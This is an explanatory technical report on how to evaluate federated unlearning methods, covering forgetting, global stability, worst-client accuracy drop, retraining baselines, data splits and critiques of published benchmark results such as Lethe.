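# Measuring unlearning quality in federated learning: forgetting, global stability and worst-client accuracy drop

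## What federated unlearning is and what has to be measured

Federated unlearning removes one participant's influence from a machine-learning model that many participants trained together without pooling their data. The participants, known as clients, may be phones, banks or hospitals. When a client withdraws, the system's operator needs a model that no longer reflects that client's contribution. The sure way to get one is to retrain from scratch without that client's data. Unlearning methods aim to approximate that result with much less work, so someone has to check how close they come.

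That check measures whether the model has forgotten the withdrawn client's data, whether its overall accuracy has held, and how much accuracy the worst-hit remaining client has lost.

### How federated averaging works

Participants in federated learning keep the raw data they collected and share only the model. In its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, lists healthcare analysis, personalised recommendations and autonomous transport among the uses of federated learning.

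The basic procedure is federated averaging (FedAvg), which Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, describe as a series of rounds. A central server holds the current model as a long list of numbers, its parameters. In each round, the server sends the model to a random selection of the available clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data, which shifts the parameters towards values that fit that data, and sends back the change in the parameters, called its update. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the model before starting the next round. Chen and Shu (2026), in *Lethe*, a benchmark for federated unlearning on medical images, ran 150 such rounds for most of their classification experiments.

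A client's weight in the average is its share of the data. If client i holds n_i of the n training examples, its weight is p_i = n_i / n, and with Δ_i for its update the server computes

w_new = w_old + p_1·Δ_1 + p_2·Δ_2 + … + p_K·Δ_K

over the K clients taking part in the round.

Take four invented hospitals that train a model to read chest scans, and follow a single parameter, which stands at 2.00 before the round.

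| Hospital | Scans | Weight p_i | Mostly sees | Update to the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, city hospital | 5,000 | 0.50 | pneumonia | +0.10 |
| B, cancer centre | 3,000 | 0.30 | tumours | 0.00 |
| C, tuberculosis clinic | 1,500 | 0.15 | tuberculosis | −0.40 |
| D, rural hospital | 500 | 0.05 | pneumonia, tuberculosis | −0.20 |

The weighted average of the updates is −0.02, so the parameter moves to 1.98. Without C, the other three would be weighted by their shares of 8,500 scans, the average would be about +0.05, and the parameter would rise to about 2.05. C reversed the direction of the step even though it holds less than a third as many scans as A.

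C could do that because its patients are unlike A's. Such differences between clients are called data heterogeneity. They can be in the labels (here, the diseases), the features (D might have an old scanner that produces greyer images) or the amount of data. Researchers often have to create heterogeneity artificially. Chen and Shu divided most of their classification datasets among 20 simulated clients so that each received an uneven mix of labels. They kept a natural division, between five hospitals, only for the Camelyon17 dataset.

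How much a withdrawal can harm the other hospitals also depends on heterogeneity. If A leaves, D still sees pneumonia but contributes few examples of it. If C leaves, D is the only hospital left with a regular supply of tuberculosis cases, and its weight among the remaining three is just under 0.06.

### Why deleting the files leaves the influence in place

If C withdraws and deletes all its scans, the parameter does not change. The review *Exploring Federated Unlearning* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the target of unlearning as the data's remaining effect on the model, which is separate from deleting the raw files from a device.

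That effect can be large. Romandini and colleagues trained image classifiers for 100 rounds, once with a particular client in the federation and once without. On a dataset of bird pictures, accuracy (the share of pictures labeled correctly) on a common test set was 70.7% with the client and 69.4% without. On the client's own training pictures, the figures were 99.5% and 68.0%, respectively. From the test set alone, the client's participation would seem to have had almost no effect.

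A client's influence on the model sometimes fades by itself after the client stops taking part. Romandini and colleagues also tested this, in a federation of 500 clients of which 4% trained in each round, with one client leaving at round 50 of 100. When all clients had similar data, the model still performed better on the departed client's examples at the end of the run than a model that had never been trained on them. When the data were heterogeneous, the difference vanished within a few rounds. An operator who cannot inspect the clients' data therefore has no easy way of knowing whether waiting will be enough.

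The server cannot simply subtract C's old updates either, because the other clients' updates depend on them. In the second round of the example, hospitals A, B and D all start training at 1.98, a value that C helped to set. They would have sent back different updates had they started near 2.05. After a hundred rounds, C has influenced every client's updates. Subtraction would also require the server to store every client's update from every round, and in systems that combine updates under encryption, the server never sees individual ones.

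Retraining without C avoids all this, but it repeats the whole series of rounds and needs the cooperation of clients that may since have gone offline or lost interest. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining took 679.1 seconds and an unlearning method called FedRecovery took about one second. Another method, FedEraser, was between 3.4 and 4.8 times faster than retraining on three datasets. These were small experiments. In a federation of hospitals, the same ratio might mean that retraining takes several days and unlearning takes an afternoon, and a new request can arrive before the retraining for the last one is done.

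### What the law asks

Many operators use federated unlearning for legal reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the grounds for erasure in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include unlawful processing of the data, and withdrawal of consent when no other lawful basis exists.

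The right to erasure belongs to individuals, but a client in a federation may hold data from one person or from many. A phone usually holds one person's data, so that person's request means removing the whole client. A hospital holds data from thousands of patients, so a request from one of them concerns only a few records. A whole hospital may leave simply because a collaboration has ended.

Whether a trained model contains personal data is a harder question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, addressed it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board considers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting somebody's data from it, or of obtaining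 them by querying it, is insignificant, given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Board lists membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data, among the attacks that a developer might test against.

The Opinion gives unlearning a modest role. The Board suggests a possible safeguard in which people can report memorised data and developers then assess unlearning techniques in response. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order measures up to erasing the whole dataset or the model itself, and they may consider whether retraining would correct the problem.

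In February 2026 the EDPB (2026) reported on how 764 organisations handle erasure, and noted that some relied on weak anonymisation instead of deletion. That July it published draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. Their central idea, as the law firm Sidley Austin explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), is that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what that party can realistically do with them. The Board had made a related point about models in its 2024 Opinion, which accepted that a model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can reach. The Opinion gives evaluators a good reason to measure, but it sets no pass mark because it leaves the judgement to regulators, case by case.

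### What can be removed, and by what methods

A removal request can concern a client, a class or single samples. Removing a client means removing the influence of everything it trained on, as when hospital C withdraws. Removing a class means removing the influence of all data with one label, such as every tuberculosis scan at every hospital. Removing samples means removing the influence of chosen examples, such as one patient's records. Client and class removal would be the same operation if hospital C held only tuberculosis cases and no other hospital had any. The rest of this report concerns client removal. The withdrawn client is the participant whose data the model must forget, the withdrawn data are that client's data, and the remaining clients are the participants that stay.

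The methods differ mainly in what they do to the model.

- Replay methods such as FedEraser store the clients' updates during training and later use them, with corrections, to rebuild the model without the withdrawn client.
- Gradient ascent turns ordinary training around and adjusts the parameters so that the model's error on the withdrawn data goes up.
- Distillation trains the model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" that stands in for a model without the withdrawn knowledge.
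- Pruning cuts out the parts of the network most closely tied to the material to be forgotten, while weight negation flips the sign of selected parameters; recovery training on the remaining clients then repairs the damage.

Recovery training is common outside the last group too. In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu ran the unlearning methods for five passes over the data and then ran five recovery rounds with the remaining clients. If those rounds use the usual weights p_i, large clients have the most influence on recovery, as they did on the original training, which is one reason to look at small clients separately.

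### Three models and three questions

An evaluation compares three models. The original model is trained by all clients before any unlearning. The retrained model is trained from scratch by the remaining clients only and serves as the baseline. The method under test turns the original model into the unlearned model. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, but evaluators retrain in experiments to learn how far a method can be trusted when retraining is impractical.

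About the unlearned model the evaluator then asks:

1. Does it treat the withdrawn data as the retrained model does?
2. Has its overall performance stayed about where it was?
3. How much has the worst-hit remaining client lost, and would retraining have cost that client as much?

Chen and Shu's results show why none of these is enough on its own. The table gives percentage accuracy on the withdrawn data and the remaining data for two of their datasets, BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans).

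| Model | Blood, withdrawn | Blood, remaining | Retina, withdrawn | Retina, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.5 | 64.2 | 23.3 | 51.8 |
| Retrained | 40.7 | 60.4 | 9.2 | 50.1 |
| Unlearned by FedRecovery | 42.2 | 61.5 | 6.2 | 49.5 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 0.0 | 7.3 | 100.0 | 33.0 |

An unlearning method that returned the original model unchanged would get the best possible scores on global stability and worst-client accuracy drop, because neither overall accuracy nor any remaining client's accuracy would change. But it would forget nothing, and its accuracy on the withdrawn blood cells would stay at 48.5%, compared with 40.7% for a model that never saw them.

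Gradient ascent fails in the opposite way. On the blood cell images, it reduces accuracy on the withdrawn data to zero, but it also reduces accuracy on the other clients' data to 7.3%. The goal is to match the retrained model, which still classifies two in five of the withdrawn images correctly because it learned the same kinds of cell from other clients. A model that gets none of them right has lost that shared knowledge too.

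On the retinal scans, the model left by gradient ascent scores 100% on the withdrawn data, against 9.2% for the retrained model. The ruined model probably predicts the same label for every scan, and that label happens to be the withdrawn client's. It is unlikely to have learned the withdrawn scans perfectly, because gradient ascent pushed it away from them.

FedRecovery stays within three points of the retrained model in all four columns, but the columns for the remaining data are averages, which can hide a large loss at one client. In the hospital example, a method might remove C's influence and, with it, much of what the model knew about tuberculosis. Accuracy would stay the same at hospitals A and B but fall by 20 percentage points at D. The average over the three remaining hospitals, weighted by number of scans, would drop by 1.2 points, which is no more than the spread Chen and Shu report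 for their retrained blood-cell model across training runs with different random seeds.

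## Choosing the withdrawal to test

The results for blood cells and retinal scans come from removing one client in each dataset. The same methods might have looked better or worse with another client, because the choice of client determines how much the retrained model differs from the original. If the remaining clients hold similar data, the retrained model learns from them most of what the original learned from the withdrawn client, and there is little to forget. If only the withdrawn client held examples of a class, the retrained model is trained without that class, and unlearning has to remove everything the original learned about it.

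In the hospital example, suppose C holds 1,400 of the federation's 1,500 tuberculosis scans and D holds the other 100. When C leaves, a retrained model can still learn something about tuberculosis from D's scans, but it could learn nothing about the disease if D had none.

### Overlap with the remaining clients

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the photographs among ten clients, removed one client, and compared the retrained model with a fine-tuned one, made by continuing to train the original model on the remaining clients' data. A parameter, α, set the overlap between clients. With α near 0, each client had a single class of its own, and with α at 10, all clients had much the same mix. The table gives percentage accuracy on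 the withdrawn data.

| α | Retrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 41.3 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 74.2 | 97.7 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 99.6 |

An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could conclude that fine-tuning unlearns perfectly (from the first test) or forgets nothing (from the last).

A withdrawal request can leave a lot to forget and still be easy to carry out. If only one client holds examples of a class, nothing in the remaining data reinforces that class, so further training erases it. When clients' data overlap, further training keeps reinforcing the patterns they share, and the model also retains what it learned from unusual photographs that a retrained model would get wrong. Romandini and colleagues saw the same contrast when they let a departed client's influence fade by itself.

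The first row is weak evidence, though, because the federation hardly learned anything with one class per client. The retrained model scored 13.9% on the common test set, where guessing would give 10%. A sole-holder test needs a model that works, and *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable split, in which each client holds five classes that all clients share and one that no other client has.

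### What the Lethe benchmark found

Chen and Shu published *Lethe* in August 2026 to test whether current evaluations can distinguish between unlearning methods. They compared twelve methods with retraining on sixteen medical datasets covering eight families of tasks: classifying 2D images, classifying 3D scans, outlining organs and lesions, removing noise from CT scans, converting one type of MRI scan into another, aligning pairs of scans, locating lesions, and answering questions about images.

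Chen and Shu tested requests to remove a client, a class or samples, though they did not test every method on every type of request. In the classification experiments, they always removed client 0, class 2 or a random 10% of samples. They ran three random seeds and scored the models on accuracy, efficiency, closeness to the retrained model and several tests for leftover traces of the removed data.

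They conclude that the difficulty of the request matters more than the choice of method. When an ordinary client leaves, the methods that preserve accuracy, which they call "gentle", cluster around the retrained model, and only the methods based on gradient ascent fall clearly below it. They argue that removing a class or a sole holder does separate the methods, so researchers should test new methods on those requests.

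The raw figures show the clustering clearly. On PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images, the retrained model scored 55.3% on the remaining clients' data, and five of the gentle methods scored between 55.7% and 57.1%. The cluster held when Chen and Shu made the clients more alike. Their significance test adds little because it compares average ranks for about a dozen methods on only four datasets. With so few datasets, two methods' average ranks must differ by roughly eight places to be significant at the usual 5% level.

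One method, FedCARE, did prove fragile under strong heterogeneity. It uses a form of gradient ascent designed to protect the remaining clients. On the colon images at α = 0.1, it scored 21.5% on the remaining data, 34 points below the retrained model. At the milder α = 0.5, it scored 68.0%, slightly above the retrained model's 67.1%, so a study that used only that setting would have missed the weakness.

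The evidence that harder requests separate the methods is weaker than the conclusion suggests. For class removal on the blood cells, the retrained model scored 64.0% on the remaining data. Pruning scored 65.0% and FedQUIT, a distillation method, scored 64.9%, while FedCARE scored 27.3% and gradient ascent 7.8%. These gaps are wide, but gradient ascent had already collapsed when an ordinary client left, and FedCARE had already fallen far behind on four of the five datasets used for class removal.

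For the sole-holder test, Chen and Shu made the withdrawn client the only holder of one class and ran eight methods on three datasets. They write that this "widens the spread among gentle methods". The table below shows the gap in accuracy on the remaining data, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the six methods that stayed closest to retraining (FedEraser, FedRecovery, FedQUIT, PUF, FedDNI and FUSED).

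| Dataset | Ordinary client, α = 0.1 | Sole holder |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Abdominal organs | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Colon tissue | 6.0 | 4.7 |

Among these six, the spread shrank on every dataset. The claim holds only if FedCARE and BFU, a Bayesian method, count as gentle. Both did much worse on the blood cells than in the ordinary test. FedCARE fell to 38.8%, compared with 67.4% for the retrained model, and BFU fell to zero. On the other two datasets, BFU had already collapsed in the ordinary test. On the organs, FedCARE came closer to the retrained model than it had before.

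Difficult requests can therefore reveal which methods are fragile, but these results don't show that such requests can rank the robust ones. The sole-holder results also omit accuracy on the withdrawn data, where a sole holder's departure should have the largest effect.

### How to tell whether there is much to forget

Chen and Shu judge difficulty by the original model's accuracy on the withdrawn data. An alternative is the drop in accuracy on those data from the original model to the retrained one. The table compares the two measures for seven of their client removals, with accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points.

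| Withdrawn data | Original | Retrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 48.5 | 40.7 | 7.8 |
| Retinal scans | 23.3 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Abdominal organs | 14.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| Colon tissue | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Questions on radiology images | 49 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Questions on pathology images | 50 | 50.9 | −0.9 |
| Lung nodules in 3D | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Original accuracy and the gap between the original and retrained models both indicate that there is more to forget on the blood cells than on the colon tissue. They disagree about the retinal scans, which have less than half the original accuracy of the blood cells but nearly twice the gap. The radiology and pathology question sets show why the gap is the better measure. The original model answers about half of the withdrawn client's questions correctly in both, but retraining removes half of that accuracy in radiology and none in pathology.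 On the lung nodules, the original accuracy is perfect, yet forgetting would not lower the task score.

The gap is a better guide than original accuracy, which mixes what the client taught the model with what the model would have learned from everyone else. Low original accuracy is just as ambiguous. Chen and Shu attribute the 5.4% accuracy on colon tissue to other clients covering the same classes, but good coverage would have raised that figure. More likely, the model never learned this client's images well.

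Small accuracy gaps still need careful interpretation. Chen and Shu do not report how much accuracy on the withdrawn data varies between seeds, so the 3.1-point drop on colon tissue could be partly chance. The colon client's drop is smaller than the blood client's in points but larger in relative terms, because the colon client loses more than half of its already low accuracy and the blood client loses about a sixth. The model may also have memorised individual examples even when the gap is small.

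An operator without a retrained model cannot compute the gap. Chen and Shu suggest that such an operator estimate difficulty from how many clients have examples of each class, whether the departing client is the only one with a class, and how unusual its data are. The simplest measure is the client's share of the examples in each class it holds. Hospital C has 1,400 of the 1,500 tuberculosis scans, or 93%, and a client that is the only holder of a class has 100%.

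### Artificial and natural clients

The overlap in a test depends on how researchers divided the data among clients. Most studies of unlearning take a single dataset and use a Dirichlet split. For each label, the researcher draws K random shares that add up to 1, one for each client, and hands out the N examples with that label accordingly:

(p_1, …, p_K) ~ Dirichlet(α), and client k receives p_k · N examples

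Each client's share averages 1/K for any α, but its standard deviation, √((K − 1) / (K²(Kα + 1))), falls as α rises. With 1,000 tuberculosis scans and 20 clients, the average is 50 scans per client, and the standard deviation is about 126 scans at α = 0.1, 48 at α = 1 and 15 at α = 10. At α = 0.1, a few clients get most of the scans and the rest get almost none. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) plots splits in which clients have only two or three classes each at α = 0.05 and a much more even mix at α = 5.

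In *Lethe*, the retrained model's accuracy on the withdrawn organ images rose from 8.1% at α = 0.1 to 82.8% at α = 0.5. Some of that increase may come from client 0 holding different data in each split.

Clients can also differ in ways that α does not control separately. *Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (2026) distinguishes the number of clients that hold a given class from the variation in how many classes each client holds, and proposes a split that sets each independently. A sole-holder test depends on the number of clients that hold the class. A random draw at α = 0.1 may produce several sole holders or none, so it is safer to assign the class by hand.

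A natural split keeps together the data that came from one hospital, one writer or one phone. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, recommends natural splits wherever possible. They preserve combinations that occur in practice, such as a small hospital with an old scanner and no cases of some diseases, but they give researchers less control and make results harder to compare across papers. A Dirichlet split changes how common each class is at a client, but *Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the examples within a class still look alike across clients.

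*What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) splits Federated EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, once by writer and once by label. It then measures the participation gap, which is how much better the model does on new examples from clients that took part in training than on examples from clients that did not. The split by label had more uneven labels but a clearly smaller participation gap. Since a withdrawn client takes no part in retraining, this suggests that a split by label, such as a Dirichlet split, can look very heterogeneous and still leave less to forget than a natural one.

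Natural boundaries between clients don't guarantee a large gap between the original and retrained models. When Chen and Shu removed one of three London hospitals from the MRI conversion task, image quality on that hospital's scans was 22.5 decibels for the original model and 22.8 for the retrained one. The retrained model did as well without that hospital's data because the task carried over so well between hospitals.

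The best plan is to use a natural split for realism and a controlled split for cases that the natural data lack. One compromise is to create artificial clients that differ in more than their labels. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) describes tools that do this by grouping images by visual similarity, or by attributes such as lighting and viewpoint.

### Six withdrawals to test

Evaluators should first test the withdrawal of a typical client, one with a middling amount of data and a label mix close to the federation's. They should pick it by a rule they set before running any method, since an arbitrary choice such as "client 0" may be typical or very odd. This case shows whether a method does damage when it has little to remove. A method that fails is not worth testing further, but a pass means little because the unchanged original model might pass too.

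The next client to withdraw is a sole holder with one exclusive class and several shared ones, as in Balordi and colleagues' setup. The retrained model should get the exclusive class entirely wrong and still recognise most examples of the others. By checking each class separately, the evaluator can then see both leftover knowledge and over-forgetting in the same client's data. The test should include fine-tuning as a control, because it may do as well as the method under study.

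Withdrawing the only client that holds a class cannot show whether unlearning harms other holders of that class. To test for that harm, the evaluator needs to withdraw a client whose data closely resemble those of clients who stay. Hospital C meets this condition because Hospital D also holds tuberculosis scans. Wei and colleagues argue that removing shared knowledge most harms the remaining clients whose data are most similar to the withdrawn data. Of the six cases, withdrawing Hospital C is the most likely to produce a large worst-client accuracy drop while average accuracy stays steady.

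In a simulation, label counts are enough to find neighbours. In a live system, the server can compare the directions of the clients' past updates. Nguyen and Pham (2026) did this with 64 clients in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*. Unlearning a client with only the 25 most similar remaining clients gave 37.7% accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 data, against 54.5% with 25 clients chosen by their own method. Accuracy on the withdrawn data was 7.7% with the similar clients and zero with their method's choice. The 7.7% is close to where it should be, since full retraining gave 6.9%, although they interpret it as knowledge flowing back from the neighbours.

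Their withdrawn client was also a simulated attacker with deliberately wrong labels. Accuracy on its data measures agreement with those labels, and the retrained model scored below 1% in five of their six settings. That is a reasonable test for removing an attacker, but we can learn little from it about what happens when an honest hospital leaves.

Withdrawing a large client shows how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable and how much the method added. If hospital A leaves, half the scans go with it and D's weight in the average doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, so even perfect retraining would change every hospital's accuracy. According to *pFedUL* (2026), a client with a larger share of the data affects the shared parameters more, and removing it takes bigger changes that put the other clients at risk. This argument is qualitative and still needs measurement. The large client should have an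 ordinary label mix, or the evaluator cannot separate the effect of size from that of rare data.

When several clients leave at once, which clients leave matters as well as how many. If hospitals C and D leave together, the federation loses all its tuberculosis data, although neither was the only hospital that had any. *FUPareto* (2026) varies the number, removing one client, five clients or 20% of the federation. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026) uses four visual domains with five clients in each. With this design, an evaluator can also vary which clients leave together, removing one client and leaving four others in its domain, or removing all five and losing the domain.

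Finally, the same clients can leave one after the other. If C leaves in March and D in June, the right baseline in June is a model retrained on A and B, just as if C and D had left together. If leaving separately puts the model further from that baseline than leaving together would, the extra distance is accumulated error. The second request may also be harder than the first, because C's departure leaves D as the only client with tuberculosis data. Replay methods have a further problem, since the updates they stored before March no longer match the steps that produced the current model.

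Chen and Shu removed three clients one after another and found that the damage to accuracy on the remaining data did not build up. They tested only two methods, PUF and FedQUIT, and had no retrained model for comparison. A fuller test would also evaluate the model on the first client's data after the last removal, to check that it has not relearned that data.

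## Building the retraining baseline

Each withdrawal needs its own baseline, because the retrained model depends on which client left. The evaluator trains this model as if the withdrawn client had never joined and keeps everything else the same. Any other difference between the original and the retrained run would look like an effect of the withdrawal.

### The retraining procedure

1. Take the original model's architecture and draw new starting parameters by the same rule.
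2. Leave the withdrawn client out from the first round and recompute the other clients' weights.
3. Keep the training settings, such as the learning rate, or retune them with as many trials as the original model had.
4. Stop by the same rule, whether that is a fixed number of rounds or a target error.
5. Repeat the run with several random seeds, and keep the division of data between clients fixed.

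Most networks start from random parameters, but Romandini and colleagues started theirs from a pretrained network. A baseline for such an experiment must start from the same pretrained network, and the evaluator should check that the pretraining data did not include the withdrawn data. Starting from the original model instead would carry the withdrawn client's influence into the baseline.

Removing a client can also change how often the others train. If the server picks two of four hospitals per round, each takes part in half the rounds. After one withdraws, each remaining hospital takes part in two thirds. This change results from the withdrawal itself, so the evaluator should keep the selection rule unchanged and report it.

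The retrained model may be unable to reach a target error, however long it trains. If hospital C, the removed client, is the only one with tuberculosis cases and the validation set includes tuberculosis scans, the retrained model will get those scans wrong. The target should therefore apply only to validation data from the clients included in the retraining run.

Too little training or tuning weakens the baseline and makes the unlearning methods look good. This may have happened in *Lethe*. FedEraser scored 82.8% on the remaining clients' organ images, against 76.4% for the retrained model, and neither figure varied by more than about two points between seeds. A method meant to imitate retraining should not beat it by six points. FedEraser may simply have trained more, since by Chen and Shu's timings it took about 1.4 times as long as retraining on this dataset. Balordi and colleagues explain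 such leads differently, suggesting that restricting the parameters a method can change may help the model generalise. Training the baseline for longer would help decide between the two explanations, because if it catches up, its original training was too short.

### From several retrained models to a baseline spread

The random seed sets the starting parameters, the clients the server picks each round and the order of the training examples. Two models retrained on the same data with different seeds will therefore differ.

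Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trace part of what remains to rounding. Training software picks the fastest way to run a calculation on the available hardware, which can change the order in which it adds numbers, and a computer may round (a + b) + c differently from a + (b + c). These errors are tiny at each step, but over a whole run they can add up to very different final parameters, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

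Balordi and colleagues ran every test 20 times, which gives an idea of how much results can vary. With a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 between five clients, their retrained models averaged 70.7% on the common test set, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. On the withdrawn data they averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so someone who retrained only once could easily have got 58% or 68%. If each repeat used a new split, part of this variation comes from the data. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the standard deviation on the withdrawn data was only 1.4 points, so evaluators can't assume that the spread measured on one dataset applies to another.

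To get the baseline spread, the evaluator takes the accuracies a_1, …, a_R of R retrained models and computes their mean and standard deviation:

m = (a_1 + … + a_R) / R

s = √( [(a_1 − m)² + … + (a_R − m)²] / (R − 1) )

Suppose R models retrained with different seeds have mean accuracy m and sample standard deviation s. An unlearned model with accuracy u has a gap of u − m. The gap is unremarkable if its absolute value is at most k·s, where k = t·√(1 + 1/R) and t is the two-sided 95% critical value of Student's t-distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, 95% of new retrained models would fall within k·s of m. k depends heavily on the number of seeds.

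| Retrained models (R) | k |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 |

With three seeds, the number used in *Lethe*, a gap has to reach five standard deviations before it is unlikely to be due to chance. A method can therefore pass because the evaluator ran too few seeds.

For Balordi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the range is about 52% to 74%. Their method, which resets the parameters most informative about the withdrawn data, averaged 66.7%, so a typical single run would pass. But they ran the method 20 times as well, and averages vary much less than single runs, so comparing them can reveal a difference that no single run could show. The two averages differ by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.5 if the runs were independent. The method probably leaves slightly too much of the withdrawn data's influence in the model.

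The evaluator should also train a separate original model for each seed and unlearn from each one. Otherwise all the unlearned models will share the quirks of one original model. The evaluator must calculate the spread separately for the withdrawn data, the common test set and each remaining client, since retraining itself may reduce accuracy for some of those clients. The evaluator can also use the same retrained models to measure how much a model memorised individual examples.

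### The ideal optimum and the retrained model

In theory, one can avoid this variation by replacing the retrained model with the best possible one. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning: a Perspective of Stability and Fairness*, do this in their proofs. They write f_i(w) for the error of parameters w on client i's data and define the average error over the remaining clients as

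F(w) = sum of p′_i · f_i(w) over the remaining clients, with p′_i = p_i / (1 − P)

where P is the withdrawn clients' total weight. The ideal optimum w* is the set of parameters with the lowest F. Their verification metric is the distance of the unlearned model w_u from that optimum:

V = E[F(w_u)] − F(w*)

E is the average over the randomness in unlearning. The second term is fixed, so V does not depend on the retraining seed. A retrained model would normally also have a V above zero, because real training stops a little short of the optimum.

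The proofs assume that each client's error function is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. The error functions of neural networks don't have that shape, and nobody can compute w* for them. In their experiments, Shao and colleagues therefore replace w* with a retrained model and error with accuracy, which makes the retrained model's own V zero by definition. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model scored 63.99% on the remaining clients and the unlearned model 63.57%, so the unlearned model's V is 0.42 points. They report no spread for these figures, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

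V also uses only the remaining clients' data, so a model could score zero without forgetting any of the withdrawn examples. Shao and colleagues check forgetting separately, on a class that only the withdrawn clients held. The original model correctly classified 77.09% of that class, the retrained model none and the unlearned model 0.3%.

### Controls and natural forgetting

The original model, unchanged, belongs beside the retrained models as a control. If its accuracy on the withdrawn data already falls within the retrained models' spread, that measure can't distinguish a working method from one that does nothing.

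The other control is the original model after further training on the remaining clients, with no unlearning step. It should get as many rounds as the method under test uses for unlearning and recovery combined. If it does as well as the method, the extra training alone may explain the method's results. Balordi and colleagues found something similar when they compared their method with a version that resets the same number of parameters in each layer but picks them at random. With heterogeneous clients, their method was clearly better, but most of the advantage disappeared after a single pass of training on the reset parameters.

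Further training without an unlearning step tests natural forgetting, and the evidence on whether that is enough is mixed. In Romandini and colleagues' experiments, a departed client left no visible trace after a few rounds when clients' data were heterogeneous, but left a lasting one when the data were similar.

When a client leaves probably matters too. According to *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, contributions made during certain critical periods of training can have unusually large and persistent effects. In Romandini and colleagues' experiment, the client left halfway through the run, while the model was still learning. A client that leaves after training has finished might have a longer-lasting effect, because later updates are usually small. They also measured only accuracy, error and prediction confidence, and a model can show no trace of a client on any of these measures and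 still reveal who took part. Natural forgetting is therefore useful as a control, but an operator shouldn't rely on it as an unlearning method without testing it on a similar federation.

### A misread baseline

Huang and colleagues wanted a more realistic test than a Dirichlet split of one dataset, so they gave each client data from one source. Clients shared a task, but their images looked different. In the digit task, clients 1 to 3 held MNIST (clean scans of handwritten digits), clients 4 to 6 held SVHN (colour photographs of digits with cluttered backgrounds) and clients 7 to 9 held USPS (also handwritten digits). In each of two further tasks, five clients held small CIFAR pictures and five held larger ImageNet photographs. The two datasets shared 9 classes in one task and 65 in the other.

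Client 1 then asked the federation to forget its class 0 examples, which are handwritten zeros in the digit task. This request is narrower than removing the whole client, but the baseline problem is the same. The table compares two of the approaches Huang and colleagues tested. "Delete" removes the examples and retrains, while "zeroing" switches off the neurons that respond most to the class. All figures are percentage accuracy.

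| Task and data | Original | Delete | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, overall | 94.09 | 95.70 | 87.16 |
| Digits, client 1's class 0 | 98.95 | 97.90 | 0.00 |
| 9 image classes, overall | 90.88 | 88.46 | 73.66 |
| 9 image classes, client 1's class 0 | 94.33 | 82.77 | 7.94 |
| 65 image classes, overall | 69.46 | 72.99 | 60.31 |
| 65 image classes, client 1's class 0 | 62.86 | 45.71 | 0.00 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that "exact retraining fails to achieve effective forgetting" on the digits, because accuracy on client 1's zeros stayed so high. This conclusion has two problems.

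Huang and colleagues define the Delete route as global retraining, but in their experiments only client 1 retrained, while the other eight clients kept their existing model. Client 1's zeros had influenced that model in every earlier round. The result is therefore a partly updated original model, not one retrained from scratch, and it can't show what exact retraining would do.

High accuracy on client 1's data would not show that forgetting had failed, even if Huang and colleagues had retrained every client. Clients 2 and 3 also hold MNIST zeros, and the original model recognised about 99% of them. A model trained without client 1's data could learn to recognise zeros from those two clients and score close to 98% on client 1's. Wei and colleagues observed this kind of overlap when they plotted how a retrained model represents images of one class. Most of the withdrawn client's images lay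 among those of the remaining clients, and the model misclassified only a small part of them. Huang and colleagues attribute the high score to the similarity between clients, yet they still count it as failed forgetting.

An accuracy of 97.90% on client 1's zeros could mean that unlearning succeeded or failed, and only a properly retrained model could show which. The drop from 98.95% is tiny. The three percentages reported for these zeros, including one for a relabelling method, match counts out of 286 images, so the drop would be three images.

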